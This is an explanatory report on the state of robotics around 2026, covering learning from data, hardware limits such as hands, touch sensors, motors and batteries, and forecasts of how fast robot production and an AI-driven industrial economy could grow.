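Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for a data-driven approach to robotics, according to The Robot Report's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics, data, and computing* (2025). Rus said that physics provides clean models for controlled settings, but that the models' assumptions fail in an ordinary kitchen. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program. This is probably the best argument for data, because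 nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong in such a task.

Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned of systems "that work, until they suddenly don't", which would be dangerous near people. An engineer with a model of the forces in a robot arm can calculate where it will fail, but with only a trained network, the engineer must search for failures or wait for them. Billard added that robot data is scarce and the variety of tasks endless, and Park said that engineers can use known principles of motion and force to decide which data to collect. Animesh Garg preferred combining the two approaches. Tedrake also expected to need both, and thought solving robotics might take decades.

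Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to get robots into service, where they can collect the missing data. Engineers can already write programs that calculate the joint angles needed to bring a gripper to a chosen point, plan a path round obstacles and filter noisy measurements, and they can test and repair each program separately. Combined with learned vision and grasping, these programs can make a robot reliable enough for customers to buy.

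He points to Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort packages. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. In four years they have sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of data, which has also helped the company build machines that stack packages. The same approach would be harder to start in homes, because the robots that many households already own, vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, collect no data about handling dishes.

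Goldberg doesn't expect humanoid robots to work as surgeons or butlers within ten years. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his median estimate for when robots will run a household entirely on their own is 2030. Each has a company built on the approach he recommends, so neither is neutral.

### What robots could do in early 2026

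In *Where Autonomy Works*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed the best-performing robot on each of 14 tasks.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Regular commercial use | picking and placing warehouse items; underwater inspection |
| Pilot use | delivering food; transporting people through large buildings |
| Works in the laboratory | sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
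| Severe limits even in the laboratory | connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Only fragments shown | assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots that mainly move around are ahead because small errors rarely matter in that work. As Rivière and Denain put it, a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking also works well, with reliability above 99%, because companies can design the warehouse around the robot.

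Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle to be a lack of transfer, meaning that skills learned in training don't carry over to new objects, places or tasks. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. For example, Physical Intelligence showed a robot opening a lockbox and a door with keys, but did not show that it could open any other lock. Laundry and tidying are the exceptions. The company's robots have folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and, after training on data from about 104 homes, have tidied unfamiliar bedrooms.

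Robots are also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. That is nearly true of a robot 3 times slower than a person, which would do about 6 hours 40 minutes of human work in that time. A robot 10 times slower would do only two hours' worth. Slowness matters less in a home, where the robot can fold the washing while everyone is out.

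### What more data achieved in 2026

AgiBot ran one of the broadest tests. It trained four versions of its model on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data, then had a robot attempt each of 100 tasks ten times with each version. The rooms and objects were new to the model, and it had no extra practice on any task. The robot's success rate rose from 17.1% to 22.6%, 27.3% and 44.1%. A second type of robot, which had supplied less than 2% of the data, improved from 13.4% to 31.1%, so the model carried over much of what it had learned from other machines.

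Success depended heavily on how much data covered each skill. The model succeeded at wiping 77% of the time with 824 hours of data, but at sweeping, a similar movement, only 3% of the time with 65 hours. It had only 16 hours of data on zips and failed in all 240 attempts. A model from Generalist had opened a zipped pencil pouch a month earlier, so the task is possible for robots.

Estimates of how much data would make such a model reliable differ widely. In AgiBot's test, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 0.21 to 0.79 as the data grew a hundredfold, so they roughly doubled with each tenfold increase. At that pace, reaching a 99% success rate, or odds of 99, would take about seven more tenfold increases, or tens of millions of years of recordings. A comparison between skills gives a much lower estimate. Skills with ten times as many hours of recordings had about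 seven times the odds of success, and at that rate about 1,000 years of recordings would be enough.

Both extrapolations go far beyond the data. The comparison between skills may overstate the benefit of more data, because developers may have more recordings of easy tasks. The comparison between versions may understate it, because all four had the same earlier training on more than 30,000 hours, which leaves less for the extra data to add.

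Developers can supplement general data by training a model on the exact task a customer wants. Generalist did this in April 2026 with about one hour of robot data per task. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), its new model succeeded 99% of the time on average. Its previous model averaged 64%, and a model without general training averaged 19%. The robot folded a box in 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier systems, and folded 200 in a row without human help. The company says some other tasks it tried didn't reach 99%.

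Xiaomi tested its model on four unfamiliar tasks, such as loading a washing machine, after training it on a total of 36 hours of examples. The model succeeded in 75% of 40 attempts, compared with 40% for an older model from Physical Intelligence. With only 40 attempts, the Xiaomi model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. In a separate test in unfamiliar rooms, 20,000 hours of handheld-gripper data raised the success rate from 26% to 75%.

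Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes perhaps the most striking case of transfer. The model folded T-shirts with an industrial robot for which the company had no folding data. The Decoder reports that it succeeded 80% of the time, as often as experienced human operators did when they first tried the task with that robot.

Each of these companies tested its own model. Independent tests are expensive because they require robots and someone to put everything back after each attempt, and they aren't always completed. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a public comparison in which some teams volunteered to judge models but didn't finish many of their assigned evaluations.

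Even accurate success rates can mislead people about how useful a robot would be. Suppose cleaning a kitchen takes 20 steps and the robot can't correct its mistakes. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it finishes the whole job without an error only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%, and at 99.9% it rises to 98%. So the ability to recover from mistakes, which Tedrake and Generalist both report, could matter as much as a higher success rate at each step.

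### Why simulation works better for walking than for grasping

The data gap would hardly matter if simulated experience were as good as real experience. A computer running 10,000 simulated robots at 100 times normal speed would produce 100,000 years of experience in about five weeks.

Simulation already works well for teaching robots to walk, because a foot usually meets a firm surface and a robot that starts to tip can correct itself with the next step. Engineers can also vary the slipperiness of the simulated floor and the weight of the robot, so that it learns a way of walking that works across all these conditions.

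Handling objects is harder to simulate because the result can depend on tiny details of contact. Suppose a robot lifts a glass between two fingers. To stop the glass from slipping, each finger must press with a force of at least

F = mg / (2μ)

where mg is the weight of the glass and μ measures the friction between finger and glass. For a glass of 300 grams and a μ of 0.5, each finger must press with 2.9 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.3, it must press with 4.9 newtons. A robot that has learned in simulation to use 3.5 newtons would drop the wet glass. Varying the friction in the simulator would teach it to press harder every time, but it might then crush a paper cup.

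Goldberg gives further reasons why simulations of robots handling objects often look right but are physically wrong. Objects bend slightly where a gripper touches them, the points of contact keep changing, and friction depends on microscopic features of the surfaces. Cloth also has no fixed shape and touches itself in new places with every fold.

A person who feels a glass slipping grips it tighter, but many robots have no sense of touch. Cameras have made up for this better than some experts expected. The designer of a set of household challenges for robots expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, he says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The company reports an average success rate of 52% across the challenges, which is still far from dependable.

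### What could a far more capable AI change?

A much more capable AI might write better simulators. It could compare thousands of recordings of real movements with simulations of the same movements, and adjust the simulated friction and stiffness until the two matched. This could work well for common materials. The AI couldn't predict whether a particular glass would be wet, but it could train the robot to check with a gentle first squeeze. Since simulated experience is so easy to generate, even a partial success would be very useful.

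Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a way to use existing simulators. Engineers recorded a task in simulation and gave the recording to the model as an example. A real robot then did the task. The model had learned how objects behave only from real data, so the recording only had to show what to do.

AI could also learn more from videos of people. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's estimate, but software struggles to recover exact three-dimensional movements from flat images. Recordings from cameras that people wear are easier to use. *EgoScale* (2026) found that predictions of hand movements improved steadily as the amount of such video grew to 20,000 hours, and that better predictions went with better results on real robots. Experiments in *UniWAM* (2026) suggest that large amounts of this video help a robot learn, but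 that small amounts can hinder it because human hands look and move differently from grippers.

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) added about 46,000 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data. The number of tasks in which the robot succeeded at least once, without practice, rose from 10 to 16 out of 20, but the gains on the hardest tasks began to level off. A better AI might extract more from the same videos, although a video rarely shows how hard someone is gripping. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that larger and more varied collections of robot data have mainly helped robots cope with new objects and places, while their precision still depends on the quality of the recordings of objects being handled.

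The largest gain may come from robots needing fewer examples of each skill. Generalist tested its GEN-1.5 model on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar. The model succeeded 59% of the time on average after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% of the time after brief training on five minutes of demonstrations. If this extends to longer tasks, a factory could teach a robot a new job in an afternoon. But the tasks were simple, and Generalist says that skills learned from one demonstration break down more easily.

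General AI models such as chatbots could help by supervising a robot's own software. Anthropic found that newer models are better at recognising when a planned movement will fail. Their supervision still made results slightly worse on tasks the robot's software could already do, but the strongest models helped with tasks it couldn't do alone. This somewhat supports the earlier argument that a capable AI should be able to operate an unfamiliar robot as quickly as a person can. Physical Intelligence's T-shirt result supports that argument more directly, though only for one task. It also suggests that a capable operator would still fail one time in five at first with that robot.

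Checking that a robot is reliable doesn't have to take long. As with battery cells, showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt takes a minute, 100 robots can finish in half an hour, while the battery in the earlier example needed 250 days. A household robot would need tests in many different homes, but these can also run at the same time.

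Training a new model takes longer. Generalist had been training GEN-1.5 for more than eight months when it announced the model in August 2026, and had started about four months before it announced the previous one. By overlapping its models this way, the company released three in nine months, while TerraPower expects to spend almost seven years on a single reactor.

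## Which robot parts limit what better software can do?

Better software can't make a robot's motors stronger or give its fingertips a sense of touch. To find out what better software could achieve with a robot's existing hardware, engineers can have a skilled person operate it by remote control. The person supplies the judgement that the robot's software lacks, so any task they complete this way is one the hardware can already do.

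### What people can do through a robot

*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) compares how people perform tasks with their bare hands and through a two-armed robot. The tasks were picking up pens, pouring water, opening boxes and folding towels. By hand, people succeeded in all 40 attempts at each task. Through the robot, with software that helped them avoid failures, they succeeded 39 or 40 times out of 40, but much more slowly. Picking up a pen took 31 seconds instead of 7.

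The robot's body is clearly good enough for these four tasks. It is less clear why the work was so slow, but the controls were part of the reason. Folding a towel took 234 seconds with virtual-reality controls and 157 seconds with the best method. Practice also affects speed. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people took 37 seconds to complete a movement task with an eye-surgery instrument by hand and 111 seconds by remote control, but the gap shrank by about 27 seconds with each attempt.

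Some company demonstrations also suggest that existing robot bodies can do more than their software allows. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently with people steering them. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* concludes that the hardware was good enough for a bartender but the software wasn't. People also steered 1X's $20,000 home robot NEO in large parts of its launch videos, according to It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* Although this makes the videos poor evidence of what NEO could do on its own, they are still good evidence of what its body could do.

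When an operator fails at a task, the cause may be the robot's body or the link between operator and robot. According to The Robot Report, operators can't feel what the robot touches or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) reviews a user study in which people using a camera-based interface failed every time they tried to wipe a whiteboard or type. In *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), a better control method cut failed grasps by 87.5% on a task with small parts, so the hand had been capable of most of the grasps that failed.

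An AI could avoid some of these problems because it could read the robot's sensors directly and set the force at each joint. Operators in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (2026) couldn't do that, and they struggled with a box, a mixer and a waffle iron. Other failures would remain whoever controlled the robot. *Dexterous Teleoperation of 20-DoF ByteDexter Hand via Human Motion Retargeting* (2025) describes a hand whose thumb can't properly oppose all the other fingers, which limits which irregular or soft objects it can handle and how well it can pass an object between fingers.

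### Hands

Newer hands are much stronger, according to their specifications, than Robonaut 2's or the Shadow hand. Pei lists a hand from the company Linkerbot that weighs 740 grams and has a rated load of 30 kilograms, more than an average man can lift with one hand.

Pinching is harder. Several new hands can press with about 15 newtons at each fingertip. Two such fingers could hold about 1.5 kilograms if the surface is dry (μ = 0.5) and 0.9 kilograms if it is wet (μ = 0.3), by the friction formula used for the glass. A cheap research hand in Pei's survey averages only 2.1 newtons and would drop even the dry 300-gram glass. These are maximum forces, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) points out that such ratings don't show how long a hand can sustain the force.

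Size and the number of joints are becoming less of a problem. The most advanced hands are about as large as a human hand and have 20 to 22 joints that move independently. Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 such joints achieved 15 to 38% more stable grasps than hands with 6 to 15, with little further gain beyond 23. Xiaomi sells such a hand, so it has an interest in this result. Pei cites a review of 125 papers that found a human-like design brings no benefit for moving objects within the hand.

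Pei considers durability under realistic loads the main limit now. Companies that install robots report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object. Leading hands are rated for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, but a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so even these hands would reach their rated life in one to two months. They could fail sooner under real loads, because some manufacturers test their hands without a load.

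Wear also makes complicated hands expensive to use. If a $6,500 hand lasts 300,000 grasps and makes 9,000 a day, it costs about $195 a day. A simple $930 hand with six joints would cost about $28 a day if it lasted as long. Software can reduce wear by making the hand grip no harder than necessary, but each grasp still causes some wear.

### Touch

Xiaomi's new hand has 1,500 sensing points, less than a tenth of the number of touch receptors in a human hand. *Robotic Physical Comparison of Biologically Motivated and Counterfactual Sensory Arrangements* (2026) reports about 70 touch nerve fibres of one type per square centimetre at the fingertip and 10 in the palm. The robot skin in *SoTa* (2026) has 202 sensing points for a whole hand, 24 of them on the index finger.

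Some robot fingertips contain a tiny camera that films the soft surface from the inside as it deforms. The manufacturer of one such hand, the Sharpa Wave, says it resolves details of 1 millimetre, or 100 points per square centimetre, which is denser than the nerve fibres of that one type. But in its standard mode the sensor gives only 30 readings a second, each about 50 milliseconds late. A glass slipping freely would fall 12 millimetres in that time. A faster mode cuts the delay to 20 milliseconds, in which the glass would fall 2 millimetres, but it needs a separate computer to process the images.

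Other sensors respond faster but detect less detail. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), no sensor type matches human skin in resolution, speed and force measurement all at once. The soft layer that makes a sensor sensitive also wears out long before the electronics beneath it. The Sharpa Wave's skin is rated for more than 100,000 presses at 40 newtons, and a busy warehouse robot could reach 100,000 presses in less than two weeks.

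Robotic touch sensors are becoming more durable. In *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation*, Cottrell, Tippur and Adelson (2026) covered a soft gel with a thin protective film and made the sensing part replaceable. In accelerated tests with sandpaper and a hard probe, their fingertip lasted more than 100 times as long as existing sensors. The tests don't show how many months it would last in a factory, but a cheap part that someone can replace quickly doesn't have to last for years.

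Robots may not need human-like skin for most tasks either. In one experiment that Pei describes, a Shadow hand kept 93% of its performance after researchers cut its touch sensors from 92 to 21. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key using only cameras. Touch matters most where cameras can't see, such as inside a bag or behind the robot's own fingers.

### Motors and reducers

An actuator is a motor or other device that moves a joint. Most robots use electric motors, which are fast but produce little torque (turning force), so many joints also have a reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong motion. *Physical AI* gives the basic relations, which in simplified form are:

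joint torque = N × motor torque × gearbox efficiency

motor inertia felt at the joint = N² × motor inertia

heat in the motor = current² × resistance

Here N is the number of turns the motor makes for each turn of the joint. Suppose a shoulder needs 90 newton-metres of torque, about the design target in *AthenaZero* (2026). Ignoring friction, the motor must supply 10 newton-metres with a 9:1 reducer, but only 1 with a 90:1 reducer. That takes a tenth of the current and produces a hundredth of the heat. However, the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, is then 100 times as large.

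When the arm hits something, that inertia can damage the gear teeth, because the impact has to speed up or stop the spinning motor through them. Friction in the gears also makes it harder to tell from the motor's current how hard the arm is pushing. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025) explains that a spring in the joint helps absorb shocks but makes the arm respond more slowly.

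AthenaZero's designers chose reducers of at most 10:1, which make the arms light and responsive but require strong motors. As the steel in a motor approaches magnetic saturation, where it can hardly be magnetised any further, extra current adds little torque and mostly produces heat. To limit this, the designers used motors with extra steel, which adds weight. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) also warns that motors with low-ratio reducers tend to overheat when producing high torque.

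Software can make better use of the same motors. Controllers trained in simulation give Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas its fluid gait, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). A controller can also rest a hot joint or hold a load closer to the body. But if a job needs twice the torque a motor can sustain, the motor would produce about four times as much heat as its cooling can remove. The robot would then have to work in short bursts or use a different motor, reducer or cooling system.

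According to Inference Magazine, ARIA is funding several alternatives. One is a set of magnets that would replace the gearbox, and another uses clutches that would let several joints share a gearbox. AI could help find good arrangements of the magnets, but someone would still have to build them and test how long they last.

### Batteries

A humanoid robot typically carries a battery of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh), according to VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a policy report that shares its title with the Shanghai monograph. Its run time is the stored energy divided by the average power:

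2,000 watt-hours / 500 watts = 4 hours

A 4 kWh battery would last eight hours, but at 250 watt-hours per kilogram its cells would weigh 16 kilograms instead of 8, and carrying the extra weight would use more power. Better hands use power too. A pair of Sharpa Wave hands draws 200 watts on average, so adding them to a 500-watt robot with a 2 kWh battery would cut the run time to less than three hours.

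McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last 8 to 12 hours. It calls the battery the main obstacle to keeping them at work, but also describes packs that can be swapped in minutes. If a swap takes five minutes every four hours, the robot can work 98% of the time. Run time therefore limits robots in a well-equipped factory much less than robots far from a charger. Software that lowered the average power from 500 to 400 watts would extend a four-hour run to five hours.

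### How long it takes to build a better body

To revise a robot hand, engineers first work out why the old version failed and design a new one. A workshop then makes moulds and other tools, suppliers deliver motors and sensors, and technicians assemble a few hands and run them until they break. Suppose diagnosis and design take 8 weeks, toolmaking 8, delivery 6, assembly 2 and testing 2, for a total of 26. Making diagnosis and design instant would cut the total to 18 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.4 times.

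AI would help more by getting the design right the first time. If a human team needs two full rounds, the work takes 52 weeks. An AI that finds a lasting design on the first try would take 18 weeks, which is 2.9 times as fast.

Endurance tests for robot hands can be short. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes a hand that opened and closed more than 400,000 times in about 90 hours without a cable failure. At that pace, a million cycles would take less than ten days. But the hand wasn't lifting anything, and tests with realistic loads can reveal other failures. A team can also 3D-print early versions instead of making moulds, as the makers of this $314 hand do.

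Whole robots take longer. The American company Figure introduced its second humanoid in August 2024 and its third 14 months later, in October 2025. Boston Dynamics showed its electric Atlas in April 2024 and the production version 21 months later, in January 2026.

Robot makers rarely publish how long each step took, so it is hard to tell whether AI has already shortened any of them. Pei describes a program that evaluated nearly 400 designs for a soft hand, which researchers then checked in more than 900 remote-controlled tasks. This is a promising way to reduce failed prototypes, but nobody measured how much time it saved.

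### Reliability and work near people

Robots already work reliably in some fixed settings. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed, according to Rivière and Denain. This task is difficult because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag.

There is much less evidence on how long robots run before something breaks than on how well they perform tasks. Figure says its humanoids ran for about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, where the forearm failed most often, but it hasn't given an average time between failures. Even with no failures, 1,250 hours would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the average was at least about 420 hours, which is less than a month of work at 16 hours a day.

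Safety rules also limit where robots can work. The main international standards, ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, concern robot arms. McKinsey describes a further standard for humanoids, ISO 25785-1, as still under development; it is meant to cover risks such as falls. A factory arm usually stops safely when someone cuts its power, but a two-legged robot may fall on the person beside it.

For now, companies mostly keep robots and people apart. Amazon's picking robot Vulcan works in an area without people, and the humanoid Digit carried containers in partly separated areas of Amazon's warehouses. Better software could help a robot notice people and predict where they will walk. Joints that yield on contact and lighter arms would make the remaining collisions less dangerous.

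### Which tasks need a better body?

The evidence supports both sides, but for different tasks.

| Task | Evidence | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels, pouring water, opening boxes | Operators succeeded at least 39 times out of 40 | Better control |
| Turning a key | A robot has done it using only cameras | Better control |
| Shifting an object from finger to finger | Some thumbs can't oppose every finger | Better hands |
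| Catching a slipping glass | One advanced touch sensor responds 20 to 50 milliseconds late | Faster touch sensors |
| Lifting heavy items all day | Some hands fail after about 50 grasps of 5 kilograms | More durable hands |

There is a strong case that existing robot bodies are good enough for slow household work and for jobs that companies can arrange around a robot. A capable AI might also learn to use an awkward hand in ways that no human operator would try. The case is weaker for fast work with fragile objects and for assembly by feel, because software can't respond to contact that the sensors miss.

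No robot hand yet combines human-like strength, touch and durability at a reasonable price. But many of these features already exist separately, and not every job needs all of them. A warehouse hand can be simple as long as it is durable, while a household hand needs more dexterity but gets far less use. At 500 grasps a day, a hand that lasts 300,000 grasps would survive for about 20 months.

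## How fast could robots multiply, and could they remove the physical limits themselves?

Robots that could do most manual work could also build laboratories, power plants and more robots. If each generation of robots built a more numerous one, factory and construction capacity, which limits energy and robotics research today, might multiply within a few years. How soon that could matter depends partly on how many robots industry can make now.

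### Current production

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates global production of five types of robots in 2025. The doubling time is how long yearly output takes to double.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
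| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

The figure for humanoids is the least reliable guide to future growth, because a small number is easy to double and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, not for work.

A shortage of reducers could also stop that growth. The humanoid in the study has six planetary reducers, a type that suits heavily loaded joints such as the hips, and the world makes about 3 million of them a year. If all of them went into humanoids, that would be enough for 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the output of 2025. Torque sensors would run short at about 1.25 million robots a year and servo motors at 4.5 million, while there would be enough cameras and batteries for far more. Very dexterous hands would make the reducer shortage worse. Tesla's Optimus has roughly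 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied this, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

A thirtyfold rise takes almost five doublings. That would take two and a half years at the humanoids' recent pace, about five years with a doubling time of one year, and about 15 years with a doubling time of three years, which is the average for all five types.

Reducer makers can expand in the meantime. Their work must be accurate to micrometres, but they don't need the clean rooms of a chip factory. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times if demand surged.

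Past emergencies give some idea of how fast industry can respond to such a shock. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar rise would give drones, robot arms and wheeled robots a doubling time of 10 to 16 months. But the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and government money.

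Building new factories also delays the start. A robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost doesn't matter, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as 6 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas factory.

Denain and Rivière think that if robots that could do most manual work appeared at the end of 2027, industry could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These figures assume that people run the expansion and that the new robots don't help much with it.

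### Targets and deliveries

Robot makers' targets have been a poor guide to their output. In January 2025, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's plan called for roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year, though he thought several thousand was more likely. The market researcher Omdia later estimated that Tesla had shipped about 150. The American company Agility set a target of 10,000 humanoids a year for its factory, but Denain and Rivière put its output at 150 to 500. China's AgiBot, however, shipped slightly more than its target of 5,000, by Omdia's count.

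Tesla began producing its Optimus robot on a high-volume line in California in October 2026. It said these were the first production-quality robots it had built, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), but it didn't say how many there were. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That is about a million a year, 65 times the world's output of humanoids in 2025. If each robot used six planetary reducers, Tesla would need twice as many reducers as the world now makes.

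According to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), Musk told investors not to expect large sales of Optimus in 2027, with the first deliveries to other companies around the end of that year. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and whichever is in shortest supply limits how fast Tesla can build it. Tesla considers the hands the hardest part to make. It also plans to use 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and collect training data, so even high early output would be weak evidence of customer demand.

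Few customers want a robot that can't yet do much, so a company has little reason to build thousands of them. A missed production target therefore doesn't prove that the company lacked parts or factory capacity.

### How cheap could a robot become?

More people would buy robots if they were cheaper. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a rough estimate that a humanoid could eventually cost about $10,000. When he wrote, a humanoid cost about $100,000 and the world made perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, so it would take ten doublings to reach the lower price.

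A $10,000 robot that worked day and night for three years would cost about $0.40 an hour. Maintenance might double that, and electricity would add about $0.03. Todd thinks running the AI could cost $10 an hour at first, but that the cost would become negligible within six years. The total would then be below $1 an hour.

His lifetime estimate looks optimistic for the hands. The $6,500 hand in the earlier example wears out after about a month of warehouse work. Replacing a pair that often would cost about $16 per hour around the clock, or $1.60 if the price fell tenfold. Cheap robots therefore depend on durable hands as well as large factories.

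Todd also asks how fast production could grow if car makers switched to robots, as they switched to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kilograms each. Even if half of that capacity were lost in the conversion, the rest would be equivalent by weight to more than 800 million 80-kilogram robots a year, a rate he thinks industry might reach in under five years. But weight is a crude measure, since a billion humanoids would also need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times the present output. Todd allows that a part like this could hold production back. If car factories proved unsuitable, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years at one doubling a year.

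### The industrial explosion

The forecasts above leave out most of the ways robots could speed up their own production. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how robots that build robots might set off very rapid growth in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and telling them what to do. This needs no new robots. By one estimate, it could double each worker's output, triple the output of firms through better organisation, and double the number of manual workers as people leave office jobs. Together these would raise physical output about tenfold.

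Robots then replace the human workers, and networks of factories make all the machines they need, including robots. This second stage could start with a doubling time of about a year. In the last stage, tiny machines build things almost atom by atom (nanotechnology), and their numbers might double in days or weeks.

The estimate of one year comes partly from a sum about how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work. If it costs $100,000, the payback time is

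$100,000 / $240,000 per year = 0.42 years, or 5 months

Robots that spent all their time making robots could then double in number every 5 months. But the $100,000 price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over many years. Doubling the number of robots every year requires a second factory within a year, and the owner has to pay for all of it at once.

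Suppose $20,000 of the robot's price is its share of a factory whose cost the owner spreads over ten years. If the number of robots doubles every T years, that share rises to $200,000/T, and the payback sum becomes

T = ($80,000 + $200,000/T) / $240,000

The answer is about 1.1 years, or two years if the whole price were factory costs. Forethought gets one to two years with a similar method, then shortens this to about a year or less because AI would replace the managers and engineers whose salaries are now part of the price.

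Another estimate compares the annual output of American factories with the value of their capital. In 2022, manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so at that rate they would take about two years to produce as much value as they hold in capital. (Forethought's page gives both figures in billions, which must be a mistake because manufacturing is about a tenth of a $26 trillion economy, but the ratio is the same.) AI management might make factories two to four times as productive, which again gives a year or less. The comparison is rough because much of that output is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build a factory.

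Growth would then speed up as robots got cheaper to make. Based on experience curves in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it takes three doublings, the first three would last a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. After these nine doublings, which would take just over five years, there would be 512 times as many robots.

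Such curves become unreliable if extended too far. When Davidson and Hadshar extend them to the largest number of robots that sunlight could power, the middle of their range gives a doubling time of a few hours and the fast end gives less than a second. They base their more cautious limit of days or weeks on biology, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. But rats eat food that plants have already made, while robots would need mines and power stations to be built as well.

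Energy also limits how fast machines could multiply. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, an economy that runs on these panels can't double in less than about eight months, however fast its robots work.

### How fast can an economy copy itself?

A payback calculation doesn't account for expanding the supply of steel, electricity and machine tools, which a fast-growing robot industry would have to do. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes this expansion by using input-output tables, the American government's records of what each industry buys from every other. The full calculation is in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

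Binder calculates the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Imagine machines worth $100 that make $150 of goods a year. They use up $60 of materials and energy, and replacing worn-out machines takes another $11. The remaining $79 can become new machines, so the stock of machines grows at a rate of 0.79 a year. In a whole economy, every good has to satisfy the same balance:

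output = amount used up in making other goods + replacement of worn equipment + g × equipment in use

Here g is the growth rate. The model looks for the mix of 398 industries, plus robots and data centres, that makes g as large as possible. With robots at $30,000 each and factories running day and night, the result is 0.788 a year. New machines start making more machines at once, so growth compounds continuously, and the doubling time is

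ln 2 / g = 0.693 / 0.788 = 0.88 years, or about 10.6 months

In that economy, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and construction almost 20% instead of 5%. Robots would account for only 1.4%, which limits the effect of their price. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise to 18 months.

The table adds three things that slow growth. The mining and energy row is based on the assumption that these sectors need twice as much equipment as now, and the delays row on the assumption that equipment takes a month to become productive and buildings take six months.

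| Added to the model | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything reinvested | 0.79 | 10.6 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |

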